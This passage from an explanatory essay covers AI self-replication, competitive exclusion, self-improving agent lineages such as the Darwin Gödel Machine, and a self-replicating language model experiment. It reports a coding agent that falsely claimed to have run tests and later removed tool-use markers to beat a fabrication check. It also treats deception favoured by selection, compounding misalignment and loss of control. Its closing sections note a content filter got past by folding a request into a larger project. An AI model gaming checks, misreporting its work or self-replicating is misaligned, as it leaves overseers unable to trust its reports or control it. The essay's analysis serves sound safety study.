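| Makes copies of itself | Yes | No, the researchers did | No |
| Keeps or passes on changes | Yes | Yes, in prompts | Yes, in its instruction file |
| Produces variation | Yes, by random errors | Yes, by rewriting prompts | Yes, by adding instructions |
| Faces selection | Yes | Yes | Only if its owner might replace it |
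| Can act on outside systems | No | No | Yes |

None of the three has every property, which fits the view that an ecosystem scenario has not begun. The OpenClaw agent would have nearly all of them if it began copying itself onto other machines, so that is a change to watch for.

Rana and Singh would require developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model versions, so that investigators could trace where a trait came from. They would also set firm conditions for release. For example, an agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke each variant and show that it shuts down when told to.

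These rules are much easier to audit than a general instruction to avoid ecosystem scenarios, but most are yes-or-no conditions, and the proposal sets no numerical limits. The most important number is how many surviving copies each unauthorised copy leaves, which is similar to the number epidemiologists use to judge outbreaks. If the number of surviving copies per unauthorised copy stays below one, the population dies out, as in the lower rows of the earlier calculation.

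Keeping this number low is also a more realistic goal than the one in the PNAS paper. Its abstract proposes restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deception gives them no advantage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers want above all for the reproduction of AI systems to remain under central human control that is "absolute and complete". Nobody can have that control over models whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded. But a downloaded model still needs a computer to run on, and cloud companies can refuse machines to programs that have no accountable owner. This would not stop every copy, and a program could get around it by breaking into other people's computers, but each machine a program failed to obtain would reduce the number of copies it made.

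## The ecological argument about competition and symbiosis with humans

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear that self-replicating AI would take resources people need to survive. Three years before their paper, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers used ecology to argue nearly the opposite in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema. They say that AI does not compete with people for resources and depends too heavily on people to do without them.

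Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar are academics in Montreal, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas leads a research group at Google. They were outsiders to artificial life when they wrote, though Agüera y Arcas has since moved closer to the field and some of his group publish at its conferences. They accept that a superintelligent AI could conceivably cause human extinction, but think this is too unlikely to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

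### How one species drives out another

Richards and colleagues first argue that more intelligent species do not naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants.

This is a good counterexample, but it isn't reassuring, because the plants did enormous damage without intelligence or hostility, as Hossaini feared simple robots might. Humans, who stand out among species for their intelligence, have also caused many extinctions.

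The essay then lists three ways in which one species can end another, and says that none applies to AI as it stands:

- Competition for resources. People supply AI with its energy, raw materials, chips and networks.
- Hunting or over-consumption. AI cannot physically hunt people. It could kill large numbers if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments can refuse to build such systems.
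- Changing the environment. AI's carbon emissions were tiny compared with those of computing as a whole, and people decide whether to build more data centres.

The last two answers depend on people staying in control, which is what is in dispute. The first is an ecological argument, but who supplies a resource doesn't determine who else could use it. Cattle eat grain that people could have eaten, even though farmers supply it.

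### Competitive exclusion

The ecological principle of competitive exclusion holds that two species cannot stably share one niche. If both need the same scarce resource and use it in the same way, the one that can live on less of it eventually replaces the other. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, on a steady ration of bacteria. Each flourished alone, but one died out when he grew them together. A different pair coexisted because they fed in different parts of the tube.

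Suppose the water contains $R$ units of food. Species $i$ grows at a rate $a_iR$ per head and dies at a rate $m_i$, so its numbers hold steady when

$$a_iR-m_i=0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad R_i^*=\frac{m_i}{a_i}.$$

If both species die at a rate of 0.1 a day, with $a_1=0.02$ and $a_2=0.01$, species 1 needs 5 units of food to maintain its population and species 2 needs 10. Species 1 keeps growing until it has eaten the food down to 5 units, when the growth rate of species 2 is $0.01\times5-0.1=-0.05$. Species 2 then shrinks by about 5% a day until it dies out, even though neither species attacks the other.

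The model also provides an answer to an argument in Agüera y Arcas's 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, one chapter of which is online as Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*. He points out that exponential growth never lasts, because it runs into physical or ecological limits. Species 1 does stop growing at 5 units of food, but by then species 2 is starving.

Machines could competitively exclude people only if both ran short of the same resource, the machines kept multiplying until that happened, nothing else limited their numbers, and they did not need the people they were displacing. These conditions do not hold today. People need food and water, machines need chips, and companies decide how many machines to run. However, people and machines both use electricity and land.

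In a hypothetical region with a fixed electricity supply, households and farms can pay up to 30 cents a kilowatt-hour before they have to leave or close, while data centres stay profitable up to 50 cents. As data centres expand, the price rises. Once it passes 30 cents, people start to leave while the data centres keep expanding. The region could prevent this by building more power stations or reserving cheap electricity for residents. If the data centres' customers were local, the data centres might also lose income as those customers left.

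Land is harder to add. A hectare of wheat yields roughly 3.5 tonnes of grain a year, enough calories for about 14 people. A hectare of solar panels in a sunny place can supply about 100 kilowatts on average, enough for some 100 AI chips and their cooling. If wheat sells for 250 dollars a tonne, the field brings in 875 dollars. If each chip earns 10 cents an hour after its other costs, the panels bring in

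$$100\times0.10\times8{,}760=87{,}600\text{ dollars}.$$

A landowner who wanted income would replace the wheat with solar panels. That does little harm while there are deserts for panels and other fields for wheat. It becomes exclusion only if the profits keep going into more chips and land until food runs short, and the people going hungry have no power to stop it. Richards and colleagues are therefore wrong that AI and people have no resources to compete for, but the overlap is dangerous only if people lose control over how those resources are shared.

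### How long AI will need people

The essay's best argument is that AI cannot maintain itself. People mine the metals, run the ships and power stations, and build the chip factories. The four write that a superintelligence would presumably see this and want to preserve humanity, since people are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people. They therefore expect mutualism, in which both sides benefit, rather than competition.

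The comparison with plants counts against the argument that an AI would preserve humanity because it depended on people. People have always depended on plants, yet they have cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age. They look after the plants they find useful. An AI that needed 100 million workers to run its supply chain would have a reason to keep those workers alive and healthy, but the other eight billion people would need some other protection.

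Richards and colleagues conceded that a superintelligence might stop depending on humans, and decide they were superfluous, if every step from mining to data-centre construction were automated. They expected this to take a long time because robotics lagged far behind AI. They also saw each major step towards automation as a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

Agüera y Arcas now seems less sure of the first point. In the Antikythera chapter, he writes that AI systems with robot bodies will "soon" take on a huge range of physical work. He also retells a thought experiment by the futurist Martin Ford that shows why people might not stop at a checkpoint. In it, aliens land and offer to work for nothing. Any business that refuses them goes bust, and any country that bans them falls behind countries that don't. Ford's concern was mass unemployment, but the same pressure would apply to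 a country that tried to stop automating just before its supply chains could run without people.

Horses show how quickly a long partnership can lose its economic basis. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced most of them. People are in a much better position than horses were, because they own the machines and can pass laws about them, but ecology does not guarantee that ownership or political power.

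Meanwhile, people are becoming more dependent on machines. Agüera y Arcas considers a nuclear explosion in space that destroys electronics across the United States. In 1924, when only half of American homes had electricity, this would not have been a catastrophe. Today it would cut off water, food and transport, and he expects mass death would follow. He uses the example to warn about nuclear weapons, but it also weakens his case about AI. If people cannot live without the machines, they cannot credibly threaten to switch them all off, even while the machines still depend on people.

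### Self-copying programs from random code

Agüera y Arcas argues, more ambitiously, that intelligence grows when separate things merge, and he draws on an artificial life experiment. Ray had written Tierra's first organism by hand. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) investigated whether self-copying programs could arise without anyone writing the first one.

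They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In their very simple programming language, ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, such as copying a byte from one position to another, and most of the rest do nothing. They then repeated these steps:

1. Pair the strings at random and join each pair end to end.
2. Run the joined string as a program, which can overwrite any part of itself, until it finishes or has read 8,192 characters.
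3. Cut it back into two strings and return both to the pool.

Nobody scored the strings, and their number never changed. At first little happened, but in 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the pool within 16,000 rounds. If $S$ is a self-copying program and $F$ is whatever string it meets, the reaction is

$$S+F\longrightarrow 2S.$$

The experimenters call $F$ "food", because the copier overwrites it.

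They also checked whether the first copiers were there by luck from the start. In runs of 128 rounds, copiers took over 3 times in 1,000. When the experimenters planted one handwritten copier, they did so in 22% of runs, so a copier present from the start would often have taken over. Even with no random mutations and a fixed schedule of pairings, about half the long runs produced a takeover. The experimenters concluded that copiers arise mostly because the programs rewrite themselves and one another. That explanation may need revising, since a later paper, *BFF* (2026), thanks a colleague for pointing out that randomness can produce self-replicators quickly.

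The result also depends on the language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest copier the team could write was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant of the language in which a copier needed only 25 bytes, but none appeared even after billions of executions. The chance that 25 random bytes match a particular sequence is about 1 in $10^{60}$.

### Does intelligence grow by merger?

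Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* (2025), begin a longer account of evolution with this experiment. Once things can copy themselves, some of them combine into larger wholes, as when simple cells joined to form complex cells and complex cells joined to form animals. Each merger pooled the partners' ability to compute, until 86 billion neurons were working together in a human brain.

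Agüera y Arcas thinks AI is the next such merger, between people and machines. In the Antikythera chapter, he says "intelligence is an ecology" of different minds that model one another. On this view, a superintelligence that filled the world with copies of itself would make itself less intelligent. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly argues that the explosion Good expected from a single machine is already under way in groups of people and AI agents.

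The 2024 experiment gives this story only partial support. On a simulated Z80, a real processor from the 1970s, the team saw several kinds of copier living together in what they call symbiotic ecosystems, but more capable copiers usually replaced these communities later. The equation above describes a takeover, in which one program survives and its copy overwrites the other. In another language, however, varied copiers kept competing long after the first takeover. No program in any of these experiments became intelligent. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes as a further limit that the rules for running the programs cannot themselves evolve.

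Uniformity could still arise even if it makes a system less intelligent, because a replicator that fills the pool destroys variety whether or not that variety would have been useful later.

Agüera y Arcas also objects to Bostrom's paperclip-making AI on the biological ground that living things do not maximise any single quantity. People sometimes prefer B to A, C to B, and yet A to C. If they were maximising some score $u$, the first two preferences would mean that $u(C)>u(B)>u(A)$, which contradicts the third. So people are not perfect maximisers, though Omohundro expected self-improving machines to remove such inconsistencies in themselves. In any case, competitive exclusion does not require a maximiser, since the Devonian plants had no score to maximise.

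### Symbiosis includes parasites

Olaf Witkowski, a program chair of the 2018 artificial life conference, made a case for symbiosis that year in response to Stephen Hawking's posthumous warning that a superintelligence might treat people as a dam builder treats an anthill. In *Symbiotic AI*, he uses "symbiosis" as biologists do, for any close relationship between different organisms. The term covers clownfish and sea anemones, which protect each other, remoras, which eat a shark's scraps without helping or harming it, and ticks, which feed on deer and may infect them. Witkowski accepts that an autonomous AI could be a parasite like the tick, and that humans could eventually die off.

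He also rejects the idea, held by Harvey, that machines will have no interest in preserving themselves. He says something like self-preservation appears very often in artificial life experiments and, like Omohundro, he thinks having a goal also leads to it. He doubts that an off switch would be enough to control such a machine and has more confidence in communicating with it.

Witkowski gives two reasons for optimism. The first is that people can reason, so an AI could explain itself to them and listen to their answers, which a dam builder cannot do with ants. The second is that people and AI are closely connected, and people would still use older, less independent systems as a buffer between themselves and the most advanced ones. He compares the relationship to a long friendship, which people do not usually end just because one friend has become richer.

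The first reason shows that negotiation is possible, but not that the stronger side would need to offer much. The second is circular. Friends stay loyal because they care about each other, whereas a tick is closely connected to a deer without caring about it. Witkowski admits that his optimism depends on the AI valuing wisdom and cooperation. Someone would have to build an AI with those values, and that is part of the alignment problem, which he thinks people overrate.

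### Becoming one individual

Paul Rainey of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, who is not an ALife researcher, asks whether people and AI could merge in a stricter sense, by becoming a single evolutionary individual. He uses that term for a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole. A human body is one, even though the ancestors of its cells lived independently.

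Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that an outside rule can start such a merger before the partners have evolved to cooperate. He illustrates this with an experiment that began with an even mixture of red and green bacteria in each of 60 wells. Every 48 hours, the experimenters kept the 30 wells whose mixture was closest to even and used each to start two new ones. Both colours survived all 35 rounds under this rule, but the faster-growing green bacteria took over every time when the experimenters chose wells at random.

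For people, the rule could require everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. Families whose members and devices worked well together would leave more descendants, and the people and devices would come to rely on each other. Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable" and worries that a state or religious group could use the inherited software to manipulate people.

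The rule would be easy to write, but evolution under it would be slow. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, while 35 human generations take nearly a thousand years. Inheritance would also be weak, because people change products often, millions of people use the same few models, and a child would probably prefer a new assistant to a copy of a parent's old one.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, suggests a faster route through businesses. Firms compete but do not normally produce offspring that resemble them. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system, someone could copy that system to a new site and hire new people to work with it, creating something like a child of the first firm. Markets would favour the combinations of people and AI that reproduced most reliably, and Rainey expects such firms to select, train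 and keep the people who comply with the AI's decisions. He also considers AI that influences human evolution without reproducing, and AI that evolves separately before forming partnerships with people. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey is setting out conditions for a merger, not predicting one.

### What the parts lose

Parts that merge into a whole lose their autonomy because selection acts on the whole. When partners can reproduce only together, a part that benefits itself at the others' expense reduces the number of offspring they all leave. Wholes that restrain such parts leave more offspring, so restraints accumulate. The parts also lose abilities that their partners supply. When restraint fails, as in cancer, cells multiply freely and can kill the body they belong to.

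Rainey's main example is the mitochondrion, the part of a complex cell that provides most of its energy. Its ancestor was a free-living bacterium that merged with another microbe, which gave rise to the nucleus. The nucleus now controls the cell, and the mitochondrion has lost most of its genes. Rainey writes that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that begins a merger will stay in control. People could end up in "an essential but subordinate role" even though they invented AI.

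His co-author on a 2025 paper, the biologist Michael Hochberg, is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Hochberg says that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, because many of life's great transitions reduced the parts' autonomy and still produced more complex and stable forms. But that stability benefits the whole, and a person might reasonably object to becoming one of its parts. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a human-AI combination could evolve as a unit without being a single mind. The people in it would then still have their own minds and, presumably unlike mitochondria, could suffer from their position.

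Evolutionary success would not mean that people were well treated, either. In the Antikythera chapter, Agüera y Arcas himself notes that farming let human numbers grow enormously but damaged the health and freedom of individual farmers for thousands of years. He also remarks that nobody thinks of battery chickens as winners, although they are very numerous. AI currently depends on people, which makes their sudden extermination less likely. That dependence does much less to prevent a gradual loss of influence, in which people remain useful but have less and less say over how they live.

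## The Darwin Gödel Machine and lineages of self-improving agents

AI systems still depend on people to design their successors, but researchers have begun to automate that work. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with one AI coding agent and grows a family tree of agents, each created when an earlier agent rewrites its own code. The group includes Jeff Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019, and presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

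The "Gödel Machine" part of the name comes from *Goedel Machines*, in which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will serve its goal better. Nobody can prove this about realistic changes to an AI system. A new testing tool, for example, may help one language model and confuse another. Zhang and colleagues' system instead makes the change, tests the result and keeps it if it works.

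### How the archive grows

Each agent consists of a language model and the Python code around it, which gives the model its instructions and tools. Only the code evolves. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then went through 80 rounds of these steps:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
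2. A separate language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, however low its score.

For an agent that solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working children, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

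$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of $0.5\times\frac15=0.10$. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent. The reason, as in Lehman and Stanley's novelty search, is that a poor performer may be a stepping stone to something better. On one benchmark, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

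### What the archive and self-modification added

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real faults in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran three reduced versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
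| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit handicapped every later agent. The version that always chose the best agent is a fairer test of whether stepping stones help. It fell about 10 points short of the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points short on Polyglot.

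The fourth row matters most for recursive self-improvement. In that version the designer never gets better, yet the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents design their own successors added another 11 points. Most of the gain therefore came from a competent language model suggesting and making changes, which requires no recursion.

These differences are uncertain. One run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, the cheaper benchmark, and its scores varied little. But picking the best of many agents on a short test favours lucky ones. The winning agent scored 38.0% on the short test but 30.7% on the whole of Polyglot, where the first agent scored 14.2%.

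The improvements were the kind a human engineer might make. Agents became able to view part of a file, replace a single passage, and choose the best of several attempts at a task. Some of the gains carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved code solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the evolved code's advantage was little more than one percentage point after the model was changed.

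Scores have since risen substantially. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system that reached 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench and 93.3% on Polyglot. That system used a newer language model, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from better self-improvement.

### An agent that defeated its test

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and little network access. Agents could change only their own Python code, and the archive recorded every change. The researchers found no malicious behaviour and are confident that the experiments were safe, but they write that scaled-up versions might not be. They also warn people who download the system that code written by a model may behave destructively even if it is not malicious.

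One experiment did produce an agent that cheated. The language model sometimes recorded that it had run software tests and that they had all passed, when it had run none. Sakana AI, which worked with Clune's laboratory, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the model later read this record and took it as evidence that its code worked.

The researchers asked the system to evolve agents that did not fabricate tool use. Whenever an agent actually used a tool, its code put special markers in the record. If the model wrote the same markers in its own text, the scoring program counted that as a fabricated tool use. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing fabrication. Another scored 2 after only two modifications because it had removed the markers. The model then had no markers to copy, so the scoring program detected no fabrications.

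The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the scoring code from them. Cheating still occurred, but less often than when the scoring code was visible. A comment in the cheating agent's code describes the edit as a switch to a more structured format. The edit may have been a deliberate cheat or a careless attempt to tidy up, but it raised the agent's score either way, just as deleting the correct answers had raised a program's score in GenProg.

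Sakana AI says the record of changes exposed the cheat quickly. Rana and Singh later asked for lineage records of this kind. Such a record is only useful if somebody examines it, and 150 rounds of changes are much easier to examine than millions.

### Harris's tree of programs

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. If that is wrong, the highest-scoring agent may not have the most successful descendants. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London and an outsider to artificial life, works out what selection would then favour.

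In his model, every program designs successors, which design successors of their own. The programs form a branching tree because a lineage never returns to an earlier design. The model is a breeder scenario because people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, although they do not control which successors a program designs. That amount of computing power is the program's fitness, $f$.

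Harris begins with the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology. Let $z$ be any measurable trait, such as honesty or speed, and $\bar z$ its average in the population. From one generation to the next, the average changes by

$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\,z\right)+\sum_n x_n^{\text{sel}}\,(z_n'-z_n).$$

The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if programs with more of the trait have higher fitness. The second is the effect of imperfect inheritance. Here $x_n^{\text{sel}}$ is the share of the next generation that descends from program $n$, and $z_n'-z_n$ is the average difference in the trait between that program's offspring and the program.

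Suppose there are equal amounts of two programs. Program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If we take fitness itself as the trait, its average at the start is 2. Selection adds 0.5, because A supplies three-quarters of the next generation. Inheritance contributes

$$0.75\,(1-3)+0.25\,(2-1)=-1.25.$$

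Average fitness therefore falls from 2 to 1.25, even though people gave more computing power to the better program. Without mutation, the second term is zero and average fitness cannot fall. A redesigned AI system may differ greatly from its parent, so the second term can outweigh the first.

The two lines then develop as follows:

| Generation | Size of A's line | Size of B's line | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
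| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 16% |
| 10 | 3 | 512 | 0.6% |

Harris measures a line's long-run success by its lineage exponent. If $Z_n(s)$ is the size of program $n$'s line after $s$ generations, the exponent is

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s},$$

which is the line's average growth factor per generation over the long run. For A it is 1 and for B it is 2. Harris proves that a line takes over the population if its exponent is higher than that of everything else combined. The fitness of the program that founded the line does not matter in the end.

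Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this mismatch in real coding agents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, they compared the scores that guide the Darwin Gödel Machine with the best results each agent's descendants later achieved. The correlation was only 0.29 on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. When they instead judged each agent by the pooled results of its lineage, the correlations rose to 0.78 and 0.63.

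They then built a system that chooses parents in this way. Its best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 tasks, against 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of two tasks, but the new system used less than half as much computing time. The evidence that an agent's score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do is therefore stronger than the evidence that the new method finds much better agents.

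### Keeping a good design

In the example, the population loses its best program because A never reproduces itself exactly. Harris shows that fitness in his model can even fall to zero. His remedy is a condition he calls $\eta$-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed chance, $\eta$, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and makes nothing but further copies of itself. If there is also an upper limit $f^*$ on the fitness that programs can reach or approach, then

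$$\bar f(t)\to f^*.$$

Suppose one in ten of each program's offspring is a locked copy. Program A leaves 0.3 units of locked copies in the first generation, and these triple every generation after that. By generation 10, A's locked copies total about 5,900 units, compared with about 460 in B's line, and make up 93% of the population.

A developer could meet Harris's condition by letting old versions compete with new ones. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine has a similar effect, since a good agent remains available as a parent even if its offspring are poor. It does not meet the condition exactly, because the agents do not multiply on their own.

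Locking preserves whatever earns computing power, which may not be what people need. Harris notes that even if fitness and usefulness are closely related, a rare program able to do unlimited harm could outweigh the good done by all the others.

### When deception pays

Harris then supposes that a program can earn computing power both by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate it. If $c$ describes its capability and $d$ its approach to deception, its fitness is

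$$f(c,d)=f_C(c)+f_D(d).$$

He proves that both parts of fitness rise towards their highest reachable values, so selection favours capability and deception together. If capability can add up to 5 to a program's fitness and deception up to 1, the best honest program has a fitness of 5 and an equally capable deceiver has 6. The deceiver's line grows 1.2 times as fast per generation, so its size relative to the honest line increases a hundredfold in about 25 generations.

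The proof needs several assumptions:

- Deception adds to fitness, and the amount it adds does not depend on capability.
- Programs can combine any level of capability with any level of deception, and pass the two on independently.
- Locking holds and fitness has an upper limit.
- Programs do not communicate, combine code from different lines or adjust their designs in response to people or other programs.

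Given these assumptions, the conclusion follows almost directly, because a sum is largest when each of its parts is largest. The dispute is over whether deception increases fitness. If evaluators catch most deceivers and cut off their computing power, honesty has the higher fitness, and the same proof shows that selection favours honest programs. Deception might also take effort away from useful work, in which case the two parts of the sum would not be independent. The result does rule out the idea that selecting hard enough for capability would eliminate deception by itself.

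Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests rather than human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling human judges, although he accepts that programs might still exploit the tests. The agent that removed its markers exploited its test. No person had judged it, but its perfect score would have misled anyone who trusted it, and people found the problem by reading the code. Such agents would stay in the population unless people deleted them, which would bring human judgement back into the selection.

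Newer systems depart from the model. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) crosses agents from different lines, so a tree cannot represent their ancestry. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes preliminary work in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents, so people no longer fix the standard of success. The Darwin Gödel Machine used the same rule for choosing parents and the same process for proposing changes throughout, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a successor called Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

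### A lineage or a single machine

Schmidhuber's machine, like Good's and Omohundro's, is a single system that improves itself in pursuit of a goal. In a lineage, many versions exist together, and their traits also depend on how people distribute computing power and what each version passes to the next. A good goal in the first agent is therefore much weaker protection than it would be in a single system. However, the people who control the computers can end one line and continue with another.

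Wang and colleagues connect the two pictures by proving that, under simplifying assumptions, anyone who knew how well each agent's descendants would eventually perform could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's machine. An ideal self-improver would judge a rewrite of itself by how well its distant descendants perform. A sufficiently capable agent might also design successors that share its goals and know how to keep people's approval. Harris's model leaves out this kind of strategy, and with it the danger that worried Omohundro most.

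AI companies are somewhere between the two. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate for August 2026. Anthropic put the February figure at under 1% in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. It based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people supervised the work. Leading a quarter of the research is still different from designing a successor, and people decide which models to train and release. But each Claude model now considerably influences the next, so faults could carry over to later models.

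The Decoder describes Anthropic's scenario for full recursive self-improvement, in which rare cases of misalignment compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". By the Price equation, this could happen in two ways. A fault could help the models that have it get computing power, or each model could design successors with slightly more of the fault than it has. Better evaluations would address the first problem. The second could continue even if people's choices between models never favoured the fault, so developers would also have to compare each new model with the one that helped build it.

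## An experiment on whether language models can evolve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model rewrites the agents' code, but an outside program stores the agents and selects which ones reproduce. Arend Hintze, an artificial life researcher at Dalarna University in Sweden and Michigan State University, asked whether a language model could handle reproduction itself. He submitted the results to the journal *Artificial Life* in November 2026 as *Self-Replicating Language Models*.

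Hintze starts by distinguishing copying from evolving. Copying a model's weights exactly a million times gives a million identical models, which leaves selection no differences to act on. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could set up a separate running copy of themselves. People have cited such results as a warning that AI may soon evolve in the wild, but systems that copy themselves exactly cannot adapt. To evolve, a model must reproduce with occasional errors, and its offspring must inherit them.

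### What von Neumann's machine could inherit

Hintze took his design from von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, which uses one description both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. The history *From Idea to Reality* stresses that von Neumann hoped machines would not only copy themselves but also evolve until they were complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems. In a December 1949 lecture, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he noted that growing crystals also reproduce by any naive definition. He suggested that one way to exclude them was to require that a self-reproducing thing be able to pass on mutations.

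His machine has four parts. Part $A$ builds whatever a description specifies, $B$ copies the description, and $C$ switches the other two on in turn. Part $D$ can do anything else. If $\phi(X)$ is the description of $X$, then

$$(A+B+C)+\phi(A+B+C+D)\longrightarrow(A+B+C+D)+\phi(A+B+C+D).$$

If a random change to one element of the description falls in the part for $A$, $B$ or $C$, the offspring has faulty reproductive machinery and is sterile. If it falls in the part for $D$, the offspring still reproduces and passes the change on. Von Neumann therefore expected most random mutations to be lethal and a few to be heritable, which is what Hintze found.

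### A text that trains its own copier

In Hintze's experiment the description, or genome, is a text that is also a computer program. A generation works like this:

1. A sealed environment, which Hintze calls the box, runs the text as a program, and the program trains a new language model.
2. The training data is the same text, so the new model learns to recite it.
3. The box prompts the new model with the phrase "Let there be life!" and records what it writes.
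4. The box runs this output as the genome of the next generation.

A language model picks each character partly by chance, so it sometimes makes mistakes when reciting the text. These mistakes are the mutations. The box supplies the computing, much as a host cell supplies a virus's machinery, but it never inspects or edits a genome. It also blocks network access and keeps each organism out of the others' files, so no offspring can simply copy its parent's weights. An earlier study, *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024), also let neural networks do the copying that an outside algorithm usually does.

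Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome and ran the experiments, with Hintze prompting it and checking its work. The genome is 1,791 bytes (roughly, characters) long and trains a model with about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze followed it for three generations and collected 20 offspring from each model. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, or 43 out of 60. If errors strike each byte independently with probability $e$, then

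$$(1-e)^{1791}=\frac{43}{60},\qquad\text{so}\qquad e\approx0.00019,$$

or about one error in 5,400 bytes. That is more accurate than copying in Tierra, but ordinary program code is much less forgiving than Ray's language, and all 17 imperfect copies were dead. One of them saved its trained model under a garbled name, so the box could not find it.

Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. In one offspring, "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and the offspring still worked. All 20 of its children inherited the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children. The comments correspond to von Neumann's part $D$, which the machine carries but does not need for reproduction.

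### Which models can write a replicator

Hintze also gave other language models a description of the box and asked each for a genome. Five of nine flagship models wrote a genome that replicated and whose offspring also replicated. The provider's content filter blocked one of the other four and another was unavailable, so five of the seven that attempted the task succeeded. Two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion parameters also succeeded, but none of the 18 mostly smaller models that Hintze ran on his own computers did. Most models had only one conversation, with up to five attempts, so a failure is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

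The blocked model, Opus 5.5, had already worked as a coding assistant in Hintze's own experiments, where it wrote every genome. The filter blocked a direct request for this work but not the same work within a larger programming project.

### From a poor copier to a good one

To test selection, Hintze needed mutations that change a replicator slightly instead of killing it. He had the program read settings, such as the size of the new model and how fast it learns, from 48 lines of comments. An error in one of these lines shifts a setting slightly. He deliberately started with an organism that copied itself poorly, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies.

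Each of 100 organisms received 40 units of computing. Training its model cost an organism $C$ units and each offspring cost one more, so it could have

$$k=\lfloor 40-C\rfloor$$

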